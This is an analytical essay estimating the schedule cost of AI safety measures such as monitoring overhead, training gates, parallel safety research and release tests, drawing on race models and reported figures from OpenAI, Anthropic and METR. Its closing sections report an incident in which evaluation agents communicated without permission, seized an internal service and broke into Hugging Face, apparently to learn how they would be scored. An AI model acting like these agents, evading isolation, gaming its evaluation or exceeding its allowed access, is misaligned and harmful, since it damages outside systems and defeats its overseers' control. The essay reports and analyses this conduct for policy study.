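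OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other evaluations to decide when a model reaches a threshold. Developers can measure perplexity throughout pretraining and estimate it beforehand from smaller runs. They could therefore see months ahead that a planned model was likely to reach the threshold, and start the monitoring work early enough to give it float.

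Under Amodei's proposal, regulators could block internal training or deployment if they considered the risk unacceptable. A developer could prepare its evidence early but could not shorten the regulator's review. If the run had to wait for approval, the developer would need to schedule that review between the last risk assessment and the start of training.

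## Pricing the safety work that runs alongside development

Parallel safety research can slow development if it takes computing power or people from work on the critical path. For example, safety tests can take computing power from post-training when both share a full cluster. On chips that would otherwise sit idle, the same research costs only salaries and electricity.

Parallel work therefore delays development when the developer is short of something it can't quickly buy. Anthropic isn't short of money. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's reading of the company's filing for its public share offering, it held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. It had also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power, and thezvi expects it to need more. But data centres take a long time to build and senior researchers are hard to hire, so a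 company in this position can't turn much of its cash into more of either over the next few months.

The effect on the schedule also depends on where the computing power for safety research comes from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Shifting computing power from customers to safety research leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, while shifting it from capability research delays them. The delay also gives safety researchers more time before each capability arrives.

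In Gan's baseline, a developer that takes computing power from customers, mostly early on, lowers the probability of catastrophe from an assumed 75% to 51%, or from an assumed 25% to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. These percentages depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody has measured. The point about dates needs fewer assumptions. However, customers' payments help fund the next generation of chips, so a developer that cut their service too far could also slow its later models.

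### Monitoring an RL run

OpenAI reported in August 2026 that its new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. Inference means running a model to produce output, and reinforcement learning (RL) needs a lot of it for the model's attempts at tasks.

OpenAI's system most often runs the checks that need the least computing power. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or piece of text, it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's reasoning and actions.

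Let T be the length of a run without monitoring and f the share of that time during which inference sets the pace. If the monitors and the run share a fixed pool of computing power, the inference takes 1.2 times as long, and the length of the monitored run is

T(1 + 0.2f)

If f is 0.7 and the developer has no spare chips for the monitors, a 10-week run takes 11.4 weeks. With enough spare chips for all the monitoring, the run still takes 10 weeks, and with enough for only part of it, the run takes between 10 and 11.4 weeks. The table gives the length of the run in weeks, with spare capacity as a percentage of the run's own inference compute. All the values of f are assumed.

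| Assumed f | No spare capacity | 10% spare | 20% spare or more |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 10.6 | 10.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11.0 | 10.5 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 11.4 | 10.6 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 11.8 | 10.8 | 10 |

In the invented 23-week schedule, post-training takes 6 weeks and is on the critical path. If all of it were RL with f at 0.7, monitoring from a fixed pool would delay release by about six days. In the variation where safeguard building takes 14 weeks, post-training has 4 weeks of float, so switching off the monitors would save no time.

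OpenAI's 20% figure is an average, and the overhead varies widely between workloads. The company hasn't disclosed how much of its total computing power it monitors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out, so outsiders can't calculate the overhead for the whole company. A spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers, but the company could still run the monitors on chips that would otherwise have served them.

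Reversing the August expansion would probably save less than 20% on the riskiest runs, because OpenAI was already monitoring its frontier RL training. The expansion mainly extended monitoring to other work with tools, including all use of Astra with tools from 7 August.

Monitors can also delay work by blocking an action, though this seems to be rare at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that the company analysed more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents, and that monitors blocked about one in 47,000 in real time. Another monitor flagged one or two records in every thousand, but it runs afterwards and so doesn't delay the agent. A model might trigger more blocks during RL than these agents did, since it is still trying out strategies.

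Some ways of making a model easier to monitor raise costs. OpenAI found that a small model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. But the small model needs more inference, and the developer has to monitor the extra inference too.

### How much safety research gets

The best current figure for the share of computing power that goes to safety work comes from Anthropic. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how they allocate computing power, and gave a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. According to Infobae, safety work, including alignment, interpretability and evaluations, received 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July.

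This figure measures actual use, so it is more informative than a pledge or a budget. But it covers only one week at one company, which decided what to count. Anthropic also cautions that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a very large model, so a small share doesn't necessarily mean a small effort. Because some evaluations must be passed before a model is released, the share for parallel research is probably below 6%.

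In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a data analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If the July week was typical, $600 million is a rough upper limit on the share used for safety work, since much of the $10 billion went on serving customers.

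Outsiders would need detailed records to check such a share. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log the chip-hours every workload uses and publish the totals by purpose. In their hypothetical examples, capability research gets 66% of computing power normally and 20% under an agreement to slow down. They argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points, it is as large as Anthropic's reported share for safety. An audit could then confirm a big shift in resources but couldn't distinguish a developer that uses 6% of its computing power for safety from one that uses 3%.

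Figures for staff are weaker. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, March 2026) gives what Olson called "a rough estimate" of safety staffing at the leading companies. Her count reportedly came to about 373 full-time safety staff at four companies, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The employee total includes sales and office staff, so safety's share of researchers would be higher. The count also leaves out engineers who spend only some of their time on safety.

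A third approach is to count publications. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* warns that its results for different companies aren't directly comparable. It uses an index of papers for Google DeepMind and blog posts for OpenAI and Anthropic, and the index probably reflects more accurately how researchers spend their time. Publication counts may also overstate safety's share of research, because companies have commercial reasons to keep capability research secret.

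In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. That August, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that people focused on the safety of very advanced AI were "increasingly marginalized".

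The pledge is not a reliable estimate of what safety gets today, and it is unrelated to the 20% for monitoring. Because the pledge was for a fixed amount, even a company that kept it would soon have given safety a much smaller share. Josh You estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing power triples each year. At that rate, an amount equal to 20% of the total in 2023 would be less than 1% of the total three years later.

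### Anthropic's transfer of staff

When Anthropic announced its six-week pretraining delay in November 2026, it had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the RL, pretraining and inference teams, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur reports that it was then moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi, so 100 people are about 2% of the company. They are a larger share of its capability researchers, but Anthropic hasn't said how many of those it has. A model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives a rough idea of the cost in time. In this model, the pace of improvement in AI software is proportional to

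(labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

According to Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, and computing power runs the tests. Researchers need that computing power to find out which ideas work, but it is useful only if they come up with tests worth running.

If all 5,300 employees worked on capabilities, losing 100 would add about two days to 26 weeks of research. Assuming only 1,000 did, losing 100 would add about 11 days. Losing senior people could cause a longer delay, because the formula treats everyone alike. The delay could also be shorter, because the model counts work done by AI as labour, so 100 people are a smaller share of total labour than of the human researchers.

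The timing may also reduce how much the transfer slows development. Scripps News reports that Anthropic is using the six extra weeks to make these moves. Engineers who would have looked after the pretraining run have less urgent work while it is on hold. Some of the security and data work they are joining has to finish before the run can start, so the transfer may even let it start sooner.

### What abolishing parallel research would save

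Suppose a developer abolishes its parallel safety research and gives the staff and computing power to capability research. Let s be the share of resources that this frees. Capability research previously had 1 − s of the total and now has all of it. If its speed rises with its resources raised to the power a, then over a period of D days

time saved = D × (1 − (1 − s)^a)

If s is 5% and a is one half, so that speed rises with the square root of resources, research becomes 2.6% faster. That saves about 4.6 days over 26 weeks.

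The square root is only one possible assumption. Extra researchers may get in each other's way or try the same ideas, which is a reason to choose an exponent below one. In Greenblatt's model, the exponents on labour and computing power add up to one, so doubling both doubles the speed. The table gives the days saved in 26 weeks under each assumption.

| What the cut frees | Exponent | Safety's share 2% | Safety's share 5% | Safety's share 10% |
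|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Computing power only, Greenblatt's model | 0.45 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| Both, square-root assumption | 0.5 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 9.3 |
| Staff only, Greenblatt's model | 0.55 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 10.2 |
| Both, Greenblatt's model | 1 | 3.6 | 9.1 | 18.2 |

If safety work gets 5% of both staff and computing power, cutting it would save about five to nine days in half a year. Counting only computing power, with Anthropic's 6% share and Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45, the saving would be 5.0 days.

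Greenblatt's exponents are a modelling choice, and outsiders have little data to test them against. In November 2026 METR published a study of the speed of research at Anthropic, based on internal data and interviews. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration over the past year to AI. Tadepalli argues that the share is below half, because Anthropic would have had good reason to increase its computing power as AI made its researchers more productive. If he is right, a developer that moves chips from safety to capabilities gains more than METR's estimate suggests.

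The table probably overstates the calendar time saved, however. It assumes that research limits the speed of development for all 26 weeks, but better ideas do little to shorten a pretraining run that has already started. If research is the limit for only half the period, the saving is half as large. The table also assumes that an interpretability researcher who switches to capability work will be as productive as the people already doing it.

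METR's main finding was that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If its speed doubles steadily over a year, it rises by 2.6% about every two weeks. Abolishing parallel safety research would thus give the company a one-time boost to a speed it would otherwise have reached about two weeks later. Even the 5.3% increase in the last row of the table, for a 5% share, would take less than a month at this rate.

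### What the cut would lose

A single useful result from parallel safety research could cancel the five to nine days saved by cutting it. If researchers halved the monitoring overhead from 20% to 10%, a 10-week RL run would take 10.7 weeks instead of 11.4, assuming f is 0.7 and there is no spare capacity. That saves 4.9 days, slightly more than abolishing all the parallel research would save in half a year under the square-root assumption.

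Parallel research can also shorten gates, as Anthropic's earlier work on misuse classifiers may have done for Claude Opus 4. In the invented schedule, each extra round of repairing a safeguard and attacking it again takes two weeks. Better methods that avoid one round that would have delayed the release save more time than ending the research would save in a year under the square-root assumption.

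Some safety research also improves the product. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including members of their safety teams, showed that people could train an AI system by repeatedly choosing the better of two examples of its behaviour. Developers later used this technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to turn language models into chatbots that follow instructions. Most safety projects never improve the product, and the developer can't tell beforehand which ones will. A company that cut them all would save the money spent on those that don't, but it would lose the occasional method that makes its models more useful.

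Automation may reduce the staff time that parallel research takes. According to Infobae, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August and contributed to more than 90% of it. In the July snapshot, safety projects received 12% of the computing power that AI agents directed, twice their 6% share of the total. Safety work therefore seems to rely on agents more than Anthropic's other research does. These figures don't measure how good the agents' safety research is, or how many hours of human work it replaces.

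Anthropic's 14-day waiting period should favour safety research as well. Once the company has cleared a new model for internal use, researchers may use it immediately for security, alignment and safety work. If the clearance comes early in the 14 days, safety researchers will have the better model for most of that time while capability researchers are still using the old one.

Automated safety research still uses computing power. If agents eventually did nearly all of the work, cutting it would free up chips but very few people. On Greenblatt's figures, a developer that used 5% of its computing power for safety research would then save about four days in half a year by abolishing that research.

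## Working out how much lead a cut would buy

A developer in a close race values the days a cut saves mainly for the lead they give it over its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which teams can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. The model doesn't include calendar time, so it can't estimate that lead in weeks, but it shows why a developer might want to cut safety work.

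### Race models

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large µ means skill matters much more than risk-taking, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

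Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, every team chooses

s = µ / (en)

or complete safety if µ is at least en. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses x / (en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team wins with a safety level of Δ/e, up to 1, where Δ is its lead in capability over the next team. The table applies the paper's formulas for the chance of a disaster, with µ set to 1.5.

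| Whose capability a team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody's | 25% | 70% | 0% |
| Only its own | 50% | 75% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 75% | 30% |

In these examples, more rivals and more enmity both make a disaster more likely. The risk is lowest when teams don't know how close their rivals are, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions. With public information and enmity e = 1, a lead of 0.3 lets the top team choose a safety level of 0.3, while a lead of 1 lets it be completely safe.

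The model is hard for a planner to use because s covers all safety work. Each unit of s lowers a team's score by one unit, so in the model, ending an interpretability project helps a team as much as dropping a mandatory test that adds the same amount of safety. But in a real schedule, a test with float adds no time, and ending parallel research saves a few days in half a year.

Separating the two kinds of safety work changes the result. Suppose a team can have an amount of safety B without lowering its score, while any further safety lowers the score as before. A team never gains by giving up B, since this makes a disaster more likely and doesn't help it win. When no team knows anyone's capability, the same calculation now gives

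s = the larger of B and µ / (en)

With five teams, e = 1 and µ = 1.5, µ / (en) is 0.3. If B is 0.5, the chance of a disaster falls from 70% to 50%. If B is 0.2, the chance stays at 70%, because each team reduces its time-consuming precautions from 0.3 to 0.1. In this version of the model, safety work that takes no extra time reduces the risk only if it adds more safety than teams cut from their other precautions.

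*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) comes closer to modelling a schedule, because states in its model can gain safety by waiting. Two rival states are developing a risky technology, such as an AI weapon. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker but safer version, or wait until it understands the technology better.

The effect of a gap depends on how hostile and capable the rivals are. If enmity is moderate, or if the trailing state has poor technology, that state holds back unless it catches up, so a gap is safer than a tie. If enmity is high and the trailing state has a fair chance of winning with its existing technology, it deploys early, and the danger falls if it catches up. A cut that widens a developer's lead could therefore discourage a rival or make it more reckless. Stafford and colleagues also find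 that making a technology slightly safer can increase overall risk, because states may then deploy a version they would otherwise have held back.

Their race ends when one state wins a decisive advantage, whereas AI companies keep releasing new models, so these findings may not apply well to AI development. The assumption that a state learns just as fast while it waits does fit, because a developer can train its next model while it tests the current one. Neither race model includes a gate that stops training, and such a gate affects a developer's lead very differently.

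### One-off and repeated savings

Suppose a developer trains one model after another. Training takes C weeks per model, and the tests before release take another r weeks. The next training run starts as soon as the previous one ends, so the tests overlap with it. Counting from the start of the first run, release number k comes at week

kC + r

Cutting the tests by x weeks reduces r but leaves C unchanged, as long as nothing else delays the release. Every release comes x weeks sooner, but the lead gained does not grow from one release to the next.

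Now suppose that a gate of g weeks precedes every training run. Release number k then comes at week

k(C + g) + r

and removing the gate brings it forward by k × g weeks. After four generations, removing a two-week gate has gained 8 weeks, while cutting two weeks of tests has gained 2. The next table shows how many weeks sooner each release comes. Its last row assumes that parallel research uses 5% of resources, that the speed of research rises with the square root of resources, and that each generation takes 23 weeks.

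| Change | First release | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cut two weeks of tests that overlap the next run | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Remove a two-week gate before every run | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Avoid a single six-week delay before the first run | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Abolish parallel safety research | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

The gain from abolishing parallel research accumulates slowly. It takes four generations, or almost two years, to exceed the gain from cutting two weeks of tests once.

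Anthropic's pretraining delay fits the six-week row if it happens only once. If the company's higher standards delayed every run by six weeks, its fourth release would come 24 weeks late. Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model helps build the next one recurs, but it adds less than 14 days of delay each time.

If a rival also drops two weeks of tests, the first developer's extra lead disappears. A lead gained by removing a training gate lasts longer. If the rival removes its own two-week gate two generations later, both companies move at the same pace from then on, but the first developer keeps the four weeks it has gained. Developers are therefore more tempted to cut training gates than tests.

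If every developer makes the same cut at the same time, nobody gains any lead. The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives a similar result when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams choose the same level of safety, so each has a 1/n chance of winning, as it would if they all took full precautions.

### When the simple sum fails

The calculation assumes that a release date has no effect on the next training run. Let φ be the share of a release delay that carries over to the next run. If every generation has x weeks of tests that the developer could cut, cutting them brings release number k forward by

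x(1 + (k − 1)φ)

If each of four generations has two weeks of tests, cutting the tests saves 2 weeks when φ is 0, 3.5 weeks when φ is 0.25, and 8 weeks when φ is 1. When φ is 1, the tests delay development as much as a gate before every run would.

Revenue and user data are two reasons φ might be above zero. Sales of one model help pay for the next. The AI Futures Project points out that a company can train on its customers' usage logs, or have an outside firm generate data with the model and send back the graded results. Its proposal for slowing development would ban both practices.

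Anthropic has large cash reserves, so it could probably still pay for its next run after a two-week delay. A smaller company might have to wait for the revenue. The effect of losing user data depends on when the next model needs it. If the data is for post-training and the release is two weeks late, the developer may be able to start pretraining on time and collect data for two weeks less.

The calculation also has to account for internal use, because a model can speed up employees' research before its public release. A developer that wants faster research gains more from shortening a review before internal deployment than from cutting the same number of days from tests after it, since only the earlier cut gives researchers the model sooner.

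The AI Futures Project has suggested letting companies use a model for AI research only some time after it finishes training, perhaps nine months. The public would then probably get each model before the company's researchers could use it this way. Under such a rule, shortening an internal review by a week would no longer speed up research.

Companies also train several models at once. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, three unreleased Anthropic models finished training in 2026, one in July, one in August–September and one in September–October. If each had needed 12 weeks of pretraining, as in the invented schedule, the runs would have overlapped. But the dates don't show which stages each model went through, so the three may have shared a pretrained model instead.

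Suppose two teams, each with its own chips, take turns producing a developer's models. The fourth model is then only the second from its team, so removing a two-week gate before every run brings it forward by 4 weeks, instead of the 8 weeks gained with a single team. But a hold on all frontier training would stop both teams, so dividing the work between them wouldn't reduce the delay.

### The gaps between developers

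Whether a few weeks are worth having depends on how close the rivals are. Amodei estimates that American companies are a few months apart, and WPXI reports him saying that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He gave these figures to explain why six weeks was a substantial concession, so he had a reason to describe the race as close.

The Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws after about six months, which fits the lower end of his range. The gap in other skills could be larger or smaller.

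Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, can be used to convert weeks into capability. The best score has been rising by about 14 to 15 points a year, or about 1.6 to 1.7 points every six weeks. The table compares several delays with the gaps Amodei describes, taking "a few months" to mean three.

| Delay | Index points | Share of a 3-month gap | Share of a 6- to 12-month gap |
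|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 weeks | 0.5–0.6 | 15% | 4–8% |
| 6 weeks | 1.6–1.7 | 46% | 12–23% |
| 8 weeks | 2.2–2.3 | 62% | 15–31% |
| 24 weeks | 6.5–6.9 | 185% | 46–92% |

Two weeks of release tests are therefore unlikely to decide which company leads, unless two rivals were going to release similar models within days of each other. A gate before every run could change the leader after several generations. A company three months ahead that waited six weeks before each run would lose its lead at the third run if its closest rival never waited.

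The conversion into points works best over long periods, because the best score jumps when a strong model comes out and doesn't move in between. It also assumes a constant rate of progress. Epoch AI has compared a straight line with other trends, including some that change pace once and some that accelerate continuously. If progress is accelerating, six weeks will correspond to more points next year than this year.

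A lead can also shrink because rivals copy. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, since they would have weaker American models to distil (use to train their own) and less advanced algorithms to steal. Similarly, if a cut in release testing brings a model out two weeks earlier, a follower that starts copying it at release also starts two weeks earlier, so the developer gains no lead over that follower.

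### What METR found at Anthropic

METR reviewed Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and found that the company's pace on well-specified tasks had about doubled from a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR's best measurement came from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the result as 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Given other uncertainties, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3.

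At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic loses as much progress in a six-week delay as it would have lost in 11.4 weeks before. The equivalent delay is 9 to 17 weeks using the confidence interval, and 8 to 18 weeks using METR's wider range.

The effect on Anthropic's lead depends on whether its rivals have sped up too. If they have, a six-week delay still brings them six weeks closer, although each week now represents more progress. A rival still working at the old pace would need 11.4 weeks to make the progress Anthropic would have made in those six. But Anthropic would extend its lead over that rival whenever it wasn't waiting, so the delay would do less harm.

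Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR's own team also had some disagreements, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

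The published measurement also has weaknesses. It covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an unsigned blog post, reports that METR's estimate fell to 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. At 1.4 times the old pace, a six-week delay loses as much progress as 8.4 weeks used to produce.

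Employees gave much higher figures in informal polls, estimating that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast at their own work. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's speed isn't the speed of the whole company. A planner who took the figure of 12 literally would greatly overestimate how much progress a week of delay would lose.

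A rival or regulator who can see only released models may underestimate how fast a developer is moving. In its documentation for a model called Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

The same acceleration can create new safety work. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, Anthropic had apparently already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. If she is right, some research that used to run alongside development may become urgent just as each week of delay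 means more lost progress.

### Fixed checks and Amdahl's law

AI doesn't speed up every step equally. Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for computers that work on parts of a problem at the same time, shows how the slow steps limit the total gain. If a share p of a job becomes q times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

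1 / ((1 − p) + p/q)

Suppose a model generation takes 24 weeks, with 22 weeks of development and a two-week human review that has to finish before the next run starts. The table shows what happens if AI speeds up all of the development but none of the review.

| Speed of development | Length of a generation (weeks) | Review's share | Weeks of review per year |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1× | 24.0 | 8% | 4.3 |
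| 2× | 13.0 | 15% | 8.0 |
| 4× | 7.5 | 27% | 13.9 |
| 8× | 4.8 | 42% | 21.9 |

Each review still takes two weeks, but reviews take up more of the year because there are more generations. Even if development took no time, the company could finish only 26 generations a year, 12 times as many as at the start. A company would therefore have a growing reason to drop the review, even if it remained just as useful.

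This example probably exaggerates the effect, because AI can't speed up every part of development. The length of a pretraining run depends heavily on the number of chips. If pretraining takes 12 of the 22 weeks and its length doesn't change, a generation still takes 15.3 weeks, including the review, even when the other ten weeks of work go eight times as fast. The review then takes up 13% of the generation instead of 42%, and pretraining is by far the biggest obstacle to a shorter cycle.

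METR measured progress per year, not generations per year. Anthropic could have doubled its pace by making each model a bigger improvement on the last while keeping generations the same length. The review would then take up the same share of the time, but each week of it would delay twice as much progress.

Amdahl's law also assumes that faster work in one step can't make up for slow work in another. Kwa, a METR researcher, examined this assumption for research (Kwa 2026), giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If half of research had been coding and the other half a strict bottleneck, faster coding could at most have doubled researchers' output, and they would have had no use for more than twice as much code.

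Kwa therefore assumes that extra code can partly make up for slower work elsewhere. On that assumption, each researcher's output rises 2.8-fold, but AI research overall speeds up only about 1.8-fold because it also needs computing power. Counting lines of code may exaggerate the gain, because AI systems can write longer programs for the same purpose and people may ask for code they hardly need.

Amdahl's law describes a mandatory review better than it describes research, because extra code can't make up for a review that has to finish before the next run starts. The developer can still shorten the review. If AI tools prepared the evidence during training, and this halved the two-week review, a generation with fourfold faster development would take 6.5 weeks instead of 7.5. People would still need time to check the tools' work, especially when the tools run on a model like the one under review.

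## Allowing for the time a cut can cost later

A developer that skips a check may still have to fix the faults the check would have caught. Fixing them later usually takes longer, and this extra time is called rework. If a cut saves t weeks and has a probability p of causing R weeks of rework, then on average

time saved = t − pR

The cut therefore saves time on average only if p is below t/R. If it saves 2 weeks but risks 6 weeks of rework, the chance of rework has to be below one third. The table gives this break-even probability for other cases.

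| Weeks saved (t) | 4 weeks at risk | 6 weeks | 12 weeks | 26 weeks |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 25% | 17% | 8% | 4% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 17% | 8% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% | 25% | 12% |

Here t is how much earlier the release happens because of the cut. If a test has enough float, t is zero, so cutting it loses time on average if there is any chance of rework. R is the extra time it takes to repair a fault late rather than early. If the repair would take one week before release and seven weeks after it, R is 6 weeks. p includes only faults that the check would have found, since other faults cause the same problems whether or not the check is run.

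A cut that loses time on average can still look successful for a while. If a cut saves 2 weeks but has a one in two chance (p = 0.5) of causing 6 weeks of rework, it loses a week on average. Yet a manager who makes it twice has a one in four chance of seeing no rework.

### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking an OpenAI test of hacking ability. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but an internal research model was responsible for most of the attack. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated without permission and about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test would score them.

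The test was part of the cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible. Training had also sometimes rewarded models for getting around restrictions.

The evaluation lacked two protections that OpenAI used elsewhere. The first was the combination of misuse classifiers, instructions to stay within bounds, and automatic review of risky actions in its products. The second was a set of monitors that read a model's reasoning during many frontier RL runs and most internal coding work.

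Staff had some warning, as the dates in OpenAI's technical report on the incident show.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Effect on OpenAI's work |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent communicating without permission, and cases of forbidden internet access | No stop reported |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that they need not stop the evaluation | The run continued |
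| 5 to 7 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken over an internal service, and repaired it | Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Evaluations continued |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in | OpenAI blocked the evaluation and initially denied research workloads in that environment outbound network access |
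| 23 July | OpenAI's response continued | Staff reported that they had shut down all work with the research model's family |
| 25 July | OpenAI's response continued | Training and use of the research model, and of models derived from it, stopped |

Besides pausing RL training for two weeks, OpenAI had to rebuild a computing cluster and its database and storage. Researchers reviewed millions of records of past model behaviour, and the company moved staff to security and alignment. Training of the research model had begun in May or June, so the shutdown on 25 July came about 4 to 12 weeks into the work, though researchers could still use what they had learned.

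Some consequences take up staff time without necessarily delaying a model. The Alabama attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). By late October, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, The Straits Times reports.

#### Clearing workloads one by one

OpenAI's conditions for resuming a workload covered its environment, network access, prompts, monitoring and review. Even lower-risk cyber evaluations did not restart automatically. On 26 August OpenAI described some research as "slowly resuming" while other work still needed upgrades. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

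When a company clears workloads one by one, a release has to wait until the last workload it needs resumes. Suppose one team has to clear ten workloads and each takes two working days. A release that needs three of them waits 6 working days if the team clears those three first, but 20 if one of them is last in the queue. A developer can therefore shorten the delay by listing the critical workloads before anything goes wrong.

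#### What the missing precautions would have cost

Only part of the two-week pause is rework. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune, and Astra's hacking ability would have required tighter security anyway. But the incident meant that OpenAI did this work with training stopped. If it had started earlier, it might have done much of the work while training continued.

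Stopping the evaluation on 27 June would probably have lost little calendar time. The evaluation tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which had gone to a limited group of customers the day before, and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. If no release depended on the results, t was zero, and even a small chance of rework was a reason to stop. The results might have informed safeguards for Astra, in which case stopping would have lost some time.

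Monitoring would also have added little time. Suppose the evaluation was on the critical path and took six days without monitors. At OpenAI's current overhead of about 20%, with no spare chips, monitors would have added at most 1.2 days. If leaving them out risked a two-week pause, it saved time on average only if the chance of that pause was below about 9%.

This assumes that monitors would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day beforehand, but the company had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the one on 27 June did not stop the run.

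The production safeguards are harder to add. OpenAI switches off misuse classifiers in such tests because it wants to measure what the model can do, and the classifiers would block much of the task. In a later test, the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT reduced attempts to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100, but they might also make a model look less capable than it is. Dropping the 198 unsolved tasks would have shortened the test by about a fifth if all tasks took equally long, but it could also understate a stronger model's capability, since that model might solve some of them.

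### Were the precautions cut for speed?

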